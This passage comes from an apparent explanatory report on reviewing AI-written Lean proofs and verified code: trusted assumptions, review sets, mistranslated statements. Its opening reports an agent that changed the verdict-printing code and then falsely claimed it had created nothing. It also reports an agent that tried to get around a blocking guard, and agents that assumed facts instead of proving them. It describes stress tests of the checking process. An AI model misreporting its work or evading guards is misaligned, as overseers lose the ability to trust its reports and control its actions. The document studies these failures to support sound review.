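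Reading the query separately can introduce further errors, since two parsers may interpret the same text differently. Reviewing agents found such a disagreement in the farm, and it let a false result pass every check. The translation checker failed that review and three others before the specification was frozen, although it had reported full success each time.

### Attacks on the farm

Philipp then attacked the farm. He first instructed agents to deceive its checks, but their safety guardrails blocked or halted the work. One agent had already changed the code that prints verdicts, though it claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp instead ran a fixed list of deliberate defects through the farm's real checks.

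The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the translation checker rejected all 39 attacks on it. The ordinary software around them did much worse. Before the final fixes, 14 of 17 attacks on the farm's process succeeded.

There were six gaps. The protection for frozen specifications did not cover every way of changing a file, and the scan for proof bypasses had two blind spots. No check looked for tests that could never fail. The agents ran the translation check because they were instructed to, but nothing blocked a change that skipped it. The code that prints the verdict was trusted, so somebody could alter it to print "verified" after a correct rejection.

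After repairs, the farm stopped every attack on the list, but this offers only limited reassurance because Philipp knew the list when he designed the repairs. The guards also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent trying to disable them might succeed. During the tests, an agent doing legitimate cleanup tried to get around a guard that had blocked it, and a separate permission system intervened.

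The paper's most useful result is the contrast between the checkers and the process. Agents wrote both, but only the checkers had machine-checked proofs. Even if the checker is excellent, the recipient of an artefact from such a system needs to know who can modify the specification, the manifest and the program that prints the result.

### Defects that passed every proof

No certificate can show that someone forgot to specify a property. *The Prover Is the Judge* (July 2026) gives several examples. Philipp supervised agents that produced cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, including a small human-written component. GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual facts it had to establish.

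Most of these proofs show only that the code is free of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array. That is all GNATprove established for the networking protocols and all the post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand quantum computers. It proved that the code computes the right result only for simpler components, including hash functions, the AES cipher and some parsers. If the ledger had only the weaker kind of proof, a `transfer` that credited the wrong account could pass.

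Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp spent about six hours on one of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, while a junior developer took six weeks to write and prove a similar version. The developer took 40 times as long, or about 20 times as long if Philipp's review and preparation of the agents' instructions are counted. This comparison covers only one developer and one module, so it indicates a large saving but can't give a reliable figure for it.

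The agent's FrodoKEM code also had a serious mistake. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove discharged every proof obligation, and the smallest size passed its test vectors, which are published inputs with known correct outputs. The test vectors for the larger sizes exposed the error. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but his results show that GNATprove had only ruled out run-time errors in FrodoKEM, so the more basic problem is that nobody had tried to prove the encoding correct.

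In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, two computers derive their session keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the initial handshake worked because it did not use the resulting keys, but the first encrypted message failed. A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have passed, since both would have swapped the same values.

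Code can return the right answer and still leak a secret through its timing, for example by taking longer when the first digit of a password is correct. A proof that the answers are correct cannot detect this, so Philipp used two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for timing leaks in some of the cryptographic code. The agents' work failed if either tool found one. These tools can miss leaks that their tests do not trigger.

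GNATprove's solvers could not prove two facts about low-level data layout, so an agent proved them in Isabelle. Unlike the other problems, these gaps in automation were visible as unproved obligations. Human review caught the agent that assumed the facts it needed instead of proving them. After Philipp banned that method, agents began excluding code from proof in many places. Some exclusions are necessary, so he still relies on people to spot the unjustified ones.

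Agents also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp did not audit these separately. If an agent misunderstands a standard, its code can be wrong and still pass its own tests. Official test vectors and independent programs are better evidence because they come from somebody else's reading of the standard. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, from the documentation of the HAMR development toolkit, gives another reason to keep testing: only tests run the unverified code at the edge of a program.

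### From the model to the deployed program

Suppose the bank's actual ledger is a Rust program with this function:

```rust
fn transfer(balances: &mut [u64], sender: usize,
            receiver: usize, amount: u64) {
    balances[sender] = balances[sender].saturating_sub(amount);
    balances[receiver] += amount;
}
```

Rust's `saturating_sub` stops at 0, like Lean's subtraction, so the Rust code looks like the same function as the Lean definition. But the theorem `transfer_total` assumes `Covered`, which means the sender has enough money, and the Rust code never checks this. An overdraft therefore creates money without contradicting the theorem.

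Lean's natural numbers also have no upper limit, but a `u64` stops at 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a credit takes a balance past that limit, the Rust program either halts or, under the usual release build settings, wraps round to a small number. The theorem about Lean's `transfer` does not cover this case because it cannot arise in the Lean model, and that model has not been checked against the program the bank runs.

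Microsoft has tried to close this gap in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure Linux use. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts from the Rust code that engineers wrote for the product. The tool Charon extracts the Rust compiler's internal version of the program, and another tool, Aeneas, translates it into Lean. AI agents then prove that the translated code meets a Lean specification of the relevant public standard.

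In these translations, an addition that exceeds the limit of a `u64` counts as a failure. A proof that `transfer` always succeeds would therefore need an extra precondition that keeps the receiver's balance within range. The translation would show the reader the second problem, which a handwritten model can leave out.

Working from the real code also uncovers bugs. SymCrypt's Rust version of SHAKE, a function that produces a stream of pseudorandom bytes, could overwrite part of its output when a program requested the stream in several pieces. A proof agent could not complete the proof for that case and drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

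The theorems in SymCrypt have preconditions too. Ho and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the remainder after division by 3,329, whose theorem applies only to numbers below 6,658. When another verified function calls it, Lean requires a proof that the number is small enough, so the precondition is always checked inside the verified code. The same would apply to `Covered`. But Lean does not check callers outside the verified code, so Ho and colleagues have to trust them to meet the preconditions of the library's public functions.

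The most reliable fix for the ledger is to put the check inside `transfer`, so that the function leaves the balances unchanged and reports an error if the amount is too large. The theorem about the total then no longer needs `Covered`. If the bank keeps the check elsewhere, the reviewer should ask to see the code that performs it.

The trusted base for SymCrypt is larger than for an ordinary Lean theorem. It includes the Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas and the specifications of the cryptographic standards. It also includes Lean's compiler, because some proofs use native evaluation. The project assumes 11 of its 133 models of processor instructions as axioms. The other 122 are short Rust models that people can test, although somebody still has to compare them with the manufacturer's manual.

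One axiom concerns a function that erases secret data by overwriting it with zeros. Compilers often remove writes that seem unnecessary, so the real function includes code to prevent this. The axiom states only that the data becomes zero. The Lean proof does not cover the compiled program, which determines whether the zeros reach memory.

The proofs do not cover timing either. Ho and colleagues write the code in a style that should avoid leaks, but test the compiled program separately. Because some leaks do not show up in the source code, Microsoft's Revizor tool analyses binaries for particular compilers and processors.

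A reviewer also has to ask which verified code is in the product. Microsoft's July 2026 post *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview builds of Windows. ML-KEM is a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key, and SHA-3 is a family of hash functions. The later technical report gives a total of 16,680 lines of verified Rust. Of these, 7,439 implement experimental algorithms that Microsoft does not distribute with SymCrypt, and 1,957 exist only to model processor instructions. That leaves at most 7,284 lines, or 44%, in the library. Microsoft generates web pages for its developers that list each verified function's preconditions, trusted models and remaining assumptions, which should make this kind of question easier to answer.

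Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*, describes another project in which software translates production code into Lean and AI agents write the proofs. The project uses comparator to stop the agents from altering the theorems, but Sun still counts the translation and the specification as trusted parts that people must review.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi went looking for such failures, so the numbers do not show how common they are, but they suggest that a reviewer should first find out which code has been verified.

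### A checklist of assumptions

A trust manifest or a page like Microsoft's can give a reviewer most of the information below. The reviewer should treat any missing entry as an open question. It may be reasonable to accept an assumption without proof, but somebody has to know about it to make that decision.

| Assumption | What the reviewer needs to see | In the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Each condition on a public function, and the code that enforces it | Which code refuses a payment larger than the balance? |
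| Proof bypasses | Every assumed fact and excluded function, with a reason | Did an agent assume that balances never exceed the `u64` limit? |
| Unverified parsers and input/output | The specification assumed for each one, and tests that run the real code | Does "5.00" in a payment message become 5 or 500? |
| Compiler and translation | Tool versions, build settings, and whether solver answers have certificates | Does the released program halt or wrap round when a number gets too large? |
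| Timing behaviour | Tests of the compiled program on named processors | Can an outsider estimate a balance from how long a refusal takes? |
| Environment | The supported hardware and operating systems, and what else can change the data | Can two servers both approve a payment of 3 from a balance of 3 before either deducts it? |

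## Finding the statements and definitions a reviewer must read

One theorem in OpenAI's October release is stated in a single line, `theorem main : MainStatement`, which contains no mathematics itself. To learn what Lean has accepted, a reviewer has to look up `MainStatement` and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. The project has 417 files containing 4,550 declarations (named theorems, definitions and axioms). *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traced the theorem's meaning to 24 of these declarations, including the theorem itself.

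These 24 declarations make up the theorem's review set, which consists of the definitions, statements and axioms that can affect the theorem's meaning. Software can find a review set because Lean records exactly what each declaration refers to.

### What a reviewer can skip

Every declaration in Lean has a type, and most also have a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type is the kind of thing it defines, and its value, or body, specifies which one. For example, the type of `total` shows that it turns a ledger into a natural number, and the body adds up the balances.

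Once the kernel has accepted a proof, the theorem's meaning does not depend on how the proof works. The AI could replace the proof of `transfer_total` with a different one without changing what the theorem means. Lean takes advantage of this too. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean usually doesn't load the proofs of imported theorems, and a library that uses the module system need not even include them.

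A reviewer cannot skip the body of a definition in the same way. If the AI changed the body of `total` to 0, its type would stay the same and `transfer_total` would reduce to 0 = 0. The kernel would accept the theorem, because 0 = 0 is true, and only someone who read the body would notice the change.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependency. A declaration A has a type dependency on B if B appears in A's type, and a value dependency on B if B appears only in A's value. For example, `transfer_total` has a type dependency on `total`, which is in its statement, and a value dependency on any lemma that only its proof uses. A reviewer can ignore the value dependencies of a theorem but has to follow those of a definition.

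### Lean Compass

Lean Atlas is a tool that draws a project's dependencies as a graph in a web browser. Its main feature, Lean Compass, finds the review set for one or more target theorems:

1. Take the graph of the project's declarations and their dependencies, leaving out Lean's standard library and Mathlib.
2. Start from the target theorems.
3. From each declaration reached, follow every dependency except the value dependencies of theorems.
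4. Repeat until there is nothing new to reach.
5. Add every axiom in the project.

Structures, abbreviations and inductive types (types defined by listing the ways to build their members) count as definitions. Running Compass on several target theorems together gives the same result as running it on each one separately and combining the lists.

### The ledger's review set

Suppose the AI tidies up the ledger file by naming the operations that read and change a balance. `Ledger` and the statement of `transfer_total` stay as they were, including the hypothesis `Covered`. The rest of the file now looks like this, without the proofs:

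```lean
def balance (l : Ledger Account) (a : Account) : Nat := l a

def setBalance (l : Ledger Account) (a : Account) (n : Nat) :
    Ledger Account := Function.update l a n

def transfer (l : Ledger Account) (sender receiver : Account)
    (amount : Nat) : Ledger Account :=
  let debited := setBalance l sender (balance l sender - amount)
  setBalance debited receiver (balance debited receiver + amount)

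def total (l : Ledger Account) : Nat := ∑ a, balance l a

def Covered (l : Ledger Account) (sender : Account)
    (amount : Nat) : Prop := amount ≤ balance l sender

def othersTotal (l : Ledger Account) (a : Account) : Nat :=
  ∑ b ∈ Finset.univ.erase a, balance l b

theorem total_split (l : Ledger Account) (a : Account) :
    total l = balance l a + othersTotal l a

theorem others_unchanged (l : Ledger Account) (a : Account) (n : Nat) :
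    othersTotal (setBalance l a n) a = othersTotal l a
```

The file has ten declarations. Compass starts from `transfer_total`, whose statement mentions `Ledger`, `transfer`, `total` and `Covered`. The body of `transfer` leads to `balance` and `setBalance`, and the search then stops because the remaining links go to the library. The project has no axioms to add.

That leaves out three declarations. Compass never reaches the lemmas `total_split` and `others_unchanged`, because only the proof of `transfer_total` uses them. It would reach the helper definition `othersTotal` only through the lemmas' statements, so it leaves that out too. The reviewer therefore has to read seven of the ten declarations, a reduction of 30%.

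The statement of `transfer_total` doesn't mention `setBalance`, so a reviewer working by eye might skip that definition. But if `setBalance` returned the ledger unchanged, `transfer` would never move any money and `transfer_total` would still be true.

### Testing the soundness claim

Yanahama and Sannai claim that if everything in the review set, Lean's standard library and Mathlib has its intended meaning, then the target theorem means what its author intended. This is partly trivial, because the target theorem is itself in the review set. The useful part of the claim is that no declaration left out of the review set can change the theorem's meaning.

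Compass can safely ignore what a theorem's proof uses, even when a definition relies on the theorem. For example, an author can prove that a number with a given property exists and then define `k` as a number chosen from those that have it. Compass keeps the theorem because its statement fixes the property and so affects the meaning of `k`. The choice of `k` can't depend on the proof, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

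Structures need more care. `MainStatement`, for instance, asserts that a certain kind of `FiniteComplex` exists. `FiniteComplex` is a structure with two fields, a number `n` and a shape built on `n` vertices. The fields appear in the type of its constructor, the function that builds a member of the structure, but not in the type of `FiniteComplex` itself. Yanahama and Sannai's definitions of the two dependencies don't mention constructors, and a tool that ignored constructors could miss conditions in a field. LeanTrace, which Shen and colleagues use to extract review sets, explicitly follows constructors. The manuscript requires the shape to be two-dimensional, and the reviewer needs the fields to see that `n` counts vertices and does not limit the dimension. No other definition in the review set imposes the limit either, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes.

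Compass's published pseudocode also doesn't follow the dependencies of the axioms it adds in its last step. If the AI replaced the hypothesis with an axiom that every transfer is `Covered`, only the proof would use that axiom, so the search would miss it. Compass would add the axiom in the last step, but the reviewer wouldn't get the definition of `Covered`. Including the axioms among the search's starting points would fix this.

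The most important limitation of Compass is that it treats the libraries as trusted and leaves their definitions off the reviewer's list. There are good practical reasons for this, since *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links in Mathlib. But a library definition can be correct and still surprise the reader. For instance, the rule that subtraction stops at 0 is in Lean's standard library, so a reviewer could read all seven declarations on the list without learning it.

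LeanTrace also stops at the libraries but lists the names and types of the library declarations it reaches. For OpenAI's theorem, it lists 152 of these, compared with 24 declarations from the project. A reviewer who knows Mathlib well will recognise most of them, and anyone else at least has a list of terms to look up.

A self-contained file provides a check that doesn't depend on either tool. If a file imports only Mathlib and Lean can interpret the theorem's statement in it, the file must contain every project definition the statement needs, because Lean would otherwise report an unknown name. Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, made such a file for their formalisation of a result on Fourier series. The file has 170 lines, compared with about 35,600 in the whole project, and comparator confirms that the project proves the statement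 in the file. A reviewer can reasonably ask the supplier of an AI-written proof for such a file.

### How much is left to read

Yanahama and Sannai tested Compass on six projects. For each target theorem, they counted the project declarations that the statement and proof depend on, directly or indirectly, and measured the share that Compass removed.

| Project | Theorems tested | Average reduction | Range | Declarations left per theorem |
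|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 99% | 99.1–99.7% | 1–2 |
| Carleson's theorem | 9 | 96.2% | 88.1–99.7% | 5–105 |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 94.4% | 89.1–99.0% | 2–14 |
| PhysLib (physics) | 5 | 69.0% | 37.0–96.0% | 11–94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 | 59.8% | 30.4–96.8% | 1–16 |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 5 | 27.3% | 11.1–51.1% | 8–22 |

For the main theorem of the Brownian motion project, the count fell from 227 declarations to 14. The Fermat figures come from Buzzard's community project and cover six milestones that Yanahama and Sannai selected from ten marked declarations.

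The results vary because some theorems depend mostly on lemmas and others mostly on definitions. The prime number theorem has a long proof, but Mathlib already defines nearly everything in its statement, so Compass leaves out almost all the project's own declarations. The XMSS project proves security bounds for a signature scheme that it has to define first, and its definitions use other definitions from the project, so Compass has to keep them all. The ledger's 30% is close to the XMSS average for the same reason.

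The last column of the table, which gives the number of declarations left to read, is more useful for planning a review than the percentages. One Carleson theorem still had 105 declarations left after an 88.1% reduction, while an XMSS theorem had only eight left after an 11.1% reduction. The 50% reduction for one of the Fermat milestones was from four declarations to two.

The percentage also depends on how the author divides up the proof. If the AI moved the ledger's two lemmas into the proof of `transfer_total`, the file would have eight declarations, and the reduction would fall to 12.5%. If it instead split the proof into 693 small lemmas and helpers, the reduction would be 99%. The reviewer would have to read the same seven declarations in both cases.

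Yanahama and Sannai present their counts as a proxy for the amount to review and acknowledge that they haven't measured reading time. The percentages probably overstate the time saved. A competent reviewer working without Compass would already skip most of the lemmas in a proof, so Compass mainly saves the work of finding the relevant definitions and making sure that none is missing. The remaining declarations also differ greatly in difficulty. Anyone can read `balance` in a few seconds, but most people would need a specialist's help with the Carleson project's `CompatibleFunctions`, a single declaration with five conditions on a family of distances.

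Moving a definition into a library shortens the list too. Becker and colleagues expect about a quarter of their 170 lines to move to Mathlib soon. The definitions will get a careful review there, but a reader who doesn't know them will still have to look them up.

Most review sets of AI-written projects seem manageable. For 201 main results from OpenAI's October release, Shen and colleagues found a median of 17 project declarations behind each statement. Half of the results had between 7 and 38, and the largest had 1,041. These counts include some declarations that Lean generates automatically.

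Nobody has yet shown that a shorter list leads to better judgements. In an exploratory test, OpenAI's Astra had access to the whole project behind `MainStatement` and did not detect that the two-dimensional requirement was missing. Shen and colleagues have designed a controlled comparison of reviewers given the statement alone, the whole project or the review set, but have not completed it.

### How AI-written libraries differ

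Two studies from November 2026 looked at how AI systems write Lean. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-written libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries in which people review every contribution. Some of the differences affect only the proofs, while others affect the declarations a reviewer has to read.

| Measure | Reviewed by people | AI-written | Part affected |
|---|---|---|---|
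| Intermediate facts stated inside proofs, per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | Proofs |
| Median proof length, in tokens | 10–17 | 22–49 | Proofs |
| Median statement length, in tokens | 31–35 | 44–49 | Statements |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | Statements |
| Declarations that are instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% | Definitions and statements |
| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | Any declaration |

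A reviewer who trusts the kernel can ignore the first two rows. They matter to anyone who wants to understand or reuse the proofs, because no other theorem can use a fact stated inside a proof.

Explicit arguments make a statement longer without changing its meaning. `transfer_total` takes the ledger, sender, receiver, amount and hypothesis `h` as explicit arguments. A Mathlib author would probably leave only the receiver and `h` explicit, since Lean can infer the other three from `h`.

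In Lean, an instance specifies which standard structure a type has, such as which distance to use between two points. With fewer instances, fewer of Mathlib's general results apply automatically to the library's own types. Having fewer instances may also mean the AI has written its own version of something Mathlib already defines, which would add to the review set. Asher and Pellegrino did not measure this.

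Other files cannot use a private declaration, but a private definition can still be part of a review set because a public definition in the same file may use it. A reviewer who wants to test the private definition on examples has to work inside the AI's file or copy the definition out. The study doesn't separate private definitions from private lemmas, so it's unclear how often this happens.

These figures describe seven libraries and can't establish that AI authorship caused the differences. Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 intermediate facts per theorem, much like the AI-written libraries, so a proof's purpose explains part of the difference in that ratio. Purpose is a less likely explanation for the differences in instances, private declarations and explicit arguments, because the archive resembles the rest of Mathlib in all three. Asher and Pellegrino also left out projects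 aimed at a single theorem, the kind a reviewer is most likely to receive.

Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied what agents choose to work on. They gave three AI models the state of nine human-written Lean projects at each step in the projects' history and asked the models to take the next step. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all older than the systems behind the recent large proofs.

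The agents mainly filled gaps. Between 59% and 92% of the declarations they modified contained a `sorry`, compared with 19% for the human authors. The agents also deleted far less than people did and seem to have treated most of the existing code as fixed.

Filling a `sorry`, which marks a gap in a proof, leaves the review set unchanged, so a reviewer who has already approved the definitions doesn't have to reread them. But people sometimes leave a `sorry` because they expect to change the statement. When an agent chose to edit a declaration with a `sorry`, the human authors later changed that declaration's signature (its arguments and type) in 25% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the project's authors had settled on the statement before the AI proved it.

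### What the displayed text leaves out

A reviewer who has the complete review set can still misread it, because Lean infers much of a statement's meaning from context. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of `3 / 2`. If nobody specifies a type, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds the result down, so it can prove that `3 / 2 = 1`.

Subtraction needs care too. One definition behind `MainStatement` describes a path as a list of vertices and counts its edges as `p.length - 1`, which is 0 for an empty list. This causes no problem because another definition, `EdgePath`, excludes empty lists, but the reviewer has to read both definitions to know that.

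Lean also fills in instances without displaying them. Another definition in the same project introduces a distance called `m`, followed by a statement that a space is geodesic. That statement depends on the choice of distance but doesn't name one. Lean uses `m` because the preceding line made it the current instance. LeanTrace can include such hidden dependencies, which a plain text search would miss, because it works from the expressions Lean produces after filling in the missing parts.

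Authors can also introduce their own notation. The Carleson project uses `dist_{x, r} f g` for the distance between two functions, measured on the ball with centre `x` and radius `r`. This is close to what a mathematician would write and makes the statements much easier to read. However, Lean replaces notation with its full meaning before the tools build their graphs, so the line that defines the notation isn't in the review set and the reviewer has to look for it separately.

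Assumptions can also come from a `variable` line far above the theorem. The ledger's `variable` line makes the number of accounts finite, although this assumption doesn't appear in the text of `transfer_total`. If the AI added `[Subsingleton Account]` to that line and used it in the proof, the theorem would apply only to ledgers with at most one account, but its text would stay the same.

Reading Lean is a separate skill from writing it. In a September 2024 post in the Zulip Chat Archive, Martin Dvořák wrote that there were plenty of guides to writing Lean but none, as far as he knew, to reading it. He wanted a short tutorial to send out with Lean projects so that people who can't write Lean could see what had been proved.

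Lean can display most of the missing information. `#check transfer_total` prints the theorem's full statement, including assumptions from `variable` lines, so it would reveal `[Subsingleton Account]`. After `set_option pp.explicit true`, Lean also prints the types and instances it has inferred, so printing `transfer` shows that its subtraction is on natural numbers. This output is too cluttered for reading a whole theorem, but a reviewer can use it to check what a particular symbol means.

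## Judging whether a formal statement says what was meant

A reviewer who has read the whole review set knows what Lean accepted but still has to compare it with the claim. That requires knowing what kinds of difference to look for, and may require asking the author what the claim was.

### How statements go wrong

Each formal statement in this table differs from its claim, and a proof of it can still pass every machine check.

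| Fault | Claim | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched definition | The program sorts every list | The program's output is always in order, which is also true of a program that always returns an empty list |
| Extra hypothesis | No transfer changes the total | No transfer that the sender can afford changes the total |
| Missing condition | Some two-dimensional shape has a certain property | Some shape has the property |
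| Replaced goal | There are infinitely many odd numbers | There are infinitely many primes |
| Wrong quantifier order | There is one limit that the balance never exceeds | On each day, there is some limit that the balance does not exceed |
| Default value | 3/2 = 1, which is false for fractions | `3 / 2 = 1` for natural numbers, which is true because Lean rounds down |

The quantifier fault is easy to overlook because both versions contain the same symbols:

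```lean
∃ limit, ∀ day, balance day ≤ limit
∀ day, ∃ limit, balance day ≤ limit
```

The first line restricts the balance, but the second is true of any balance, because the limit for each day can be that day's balance.

Most of these faults make the statement weaker than the claim. A weaker statement is easier to prove, so the proof passes the checker without a warning. People are more likely to notice a fault that makes the statement stronger, because the stronger statement is often false and the AI can't prove it.

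Leaving out a condition makes a theorem about every number stronger, because it then covers more numbers, but it makes a theorem that something exists easier to prove, because more things then qualify. OpenAI's `MainStatement` asserts that something exists, so its omission of the two-dimensional requirement makes it easier to prove.

The example of the odd numbers comes from *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). It is unusual because the replacement, that there are infinitely many primes, is stronger than the original claim, that there are infinitely many odd numbers. Only one prime is even, so the original claim follows from the replacement in a line or two. The replacement is still a different theorem, and a reviewer should record it as one.

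Default values can also hide that something doesn't exist. Lean's `sInf` returns the least member of a set of natural numbers. An empty set has no least member, but the function has to return something, so it returns 0. Bastounis and colleagues define n as the least natural number for which x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A Lean file that uses `sInf` nevertheless gives n the value 0, sets r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, and proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is correct, but r is undefined in the original text.

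### The same theorem by a different proof

Eigner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An artefact is statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, including every quantitative detail and the existence of every object the claim mentions. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's own reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but checking whether the written proof is right also requires argument-faithfulness.

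Bastounis and colleagues give an example of a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true but doesn't show whether the written proof is correct. An AI that has to produce Lean code that compiles will tend to make such repairs, since it cannot succeed by following a wrong argument faithfully.

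Their main example is far larger and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under these equations. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which came with a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AI agents reached the proof about 88 hours after launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

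Bastounis and colleagues compared passages of the written paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function of two periodic variables and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of the solution, written N⁻¹F, and its first m derivatives:

```text
Paper:  N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives  ≤  C × (F and its first m + 4 derivatives)
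Lean:   N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives  ≤  K × (F and its first m + 5 derivatives)
```

Both proofs break F up into waves. Solving the equation can magnify a wave roughly in proportion to its frequency k, which uses up one of the extra derivatives. In the paper, the other three make each wave's contribution shrink like 1/k³, which is fast enough in two dimensions for the contributions to have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative, which makes its estimate weaker. That estimate is enough for the Lean proof to reach its own main theorem, but it does not confirm the paper's estimate.

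The other discrepancy is in a proof that a solution is unique. The paper takes two solutions and shows that the difference between them is zero. On the way, it bounds a term that involves the pressure in a region of radius R:

```text
Paper:  (C / R) × [ (B + 1) × B^(1/2)  +  R^(−3/4) × B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   C × [ (B^(1/2) + 1) × (A / R + 1 / R²)  +  R^(−7/4) × B^(3/4) ]
```

B measures the difference between the two velocities within the region, and A measures how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper bounds B in terms of A but not the reverse, so A can't be removed from the Lean bound to recover the printed one. The bounds differ because the paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof avoids that theorem by working with the gradient of the velocity difference, which introduces A.

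The Lean version is worse in some respects, but it holds at every time, while the paper's bound holds at almost every time. Its quantifiers are also in the right order, with a single constant C that works for every R.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. They predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but they have made only preliminary checks, so their prediction is not yet evidence.

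Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy and that the team noticed it only after two weeks of detailed checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports the company's explanation that its models may have produced two different proofs, and says Hansen believes the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. Kevin Buzzard commented that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

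OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the discrepancies don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate elsewhere or learn from its argument. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. A reader who gets stuck on a difficult page may be tempted to trust it because Lean accepted "the proof", even though Lean accepted something different from what these two passages say.

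### What undecidability rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof extends the example of the missing n to arbitrary polynomial equations. An author picks an equation with at least nine unknowns besides n, and defines n as the least natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If n exists, the statement is true and easy to translate. If n does not exist, r is undefined, and a faithful translator has to refuse the statement.

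To know when to refuse, the translator must determine whether n exists. This is harder than determining whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers, which no algorithm can do for every equation. Suppose the translator could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. For each candidate n, it could then find out whether a search for a solution would ever stop, and therefore whether a solution exists. It would eventually find an n with no solution if there were one, but otherwise it would go on testing values forever. Bastounis and colleagues show that more elaborate definitions make the problem harder again, without any upper limit.

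The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct refusal. It does not rule out a translator that is right on nearly all the texts people write, or one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Programmers face a similar limit, because no algorithm can tell for every recursive function whether it stops. By default, Lean accepts a recursive function only once it has a proof that the function stops, so it rejects some that do stop.

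The difficulty in the proof also differs from those in the Navier–Stokes comparison, where anyone who understands both texts can see that m + 4 isn't m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues connect their theorem with a project in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, couldn't find one without a fatal error. This is good evidence that the system translated badly, but it has little to do with undecidability, because textbook statements seldom depend on whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution, and Lean experts spotted the errors quickly.

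The theorem also does not show that people do better than computers. Nobody has a general method for these equations that a computer could not follow. Eigner and colleagues infer from the theorem that a person has to stay involved in checking, but the theorem alone does not imply this. A better reason to involve a person is that some questions about a claim are about what its author meant.

### Questions that an author can settle

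Eigner and colleagues tested their software on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true only if its author meant 0.37 as a rounded figure. The software tested both the exact and rounded versions using three tools. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB's results were inconclusive for both.

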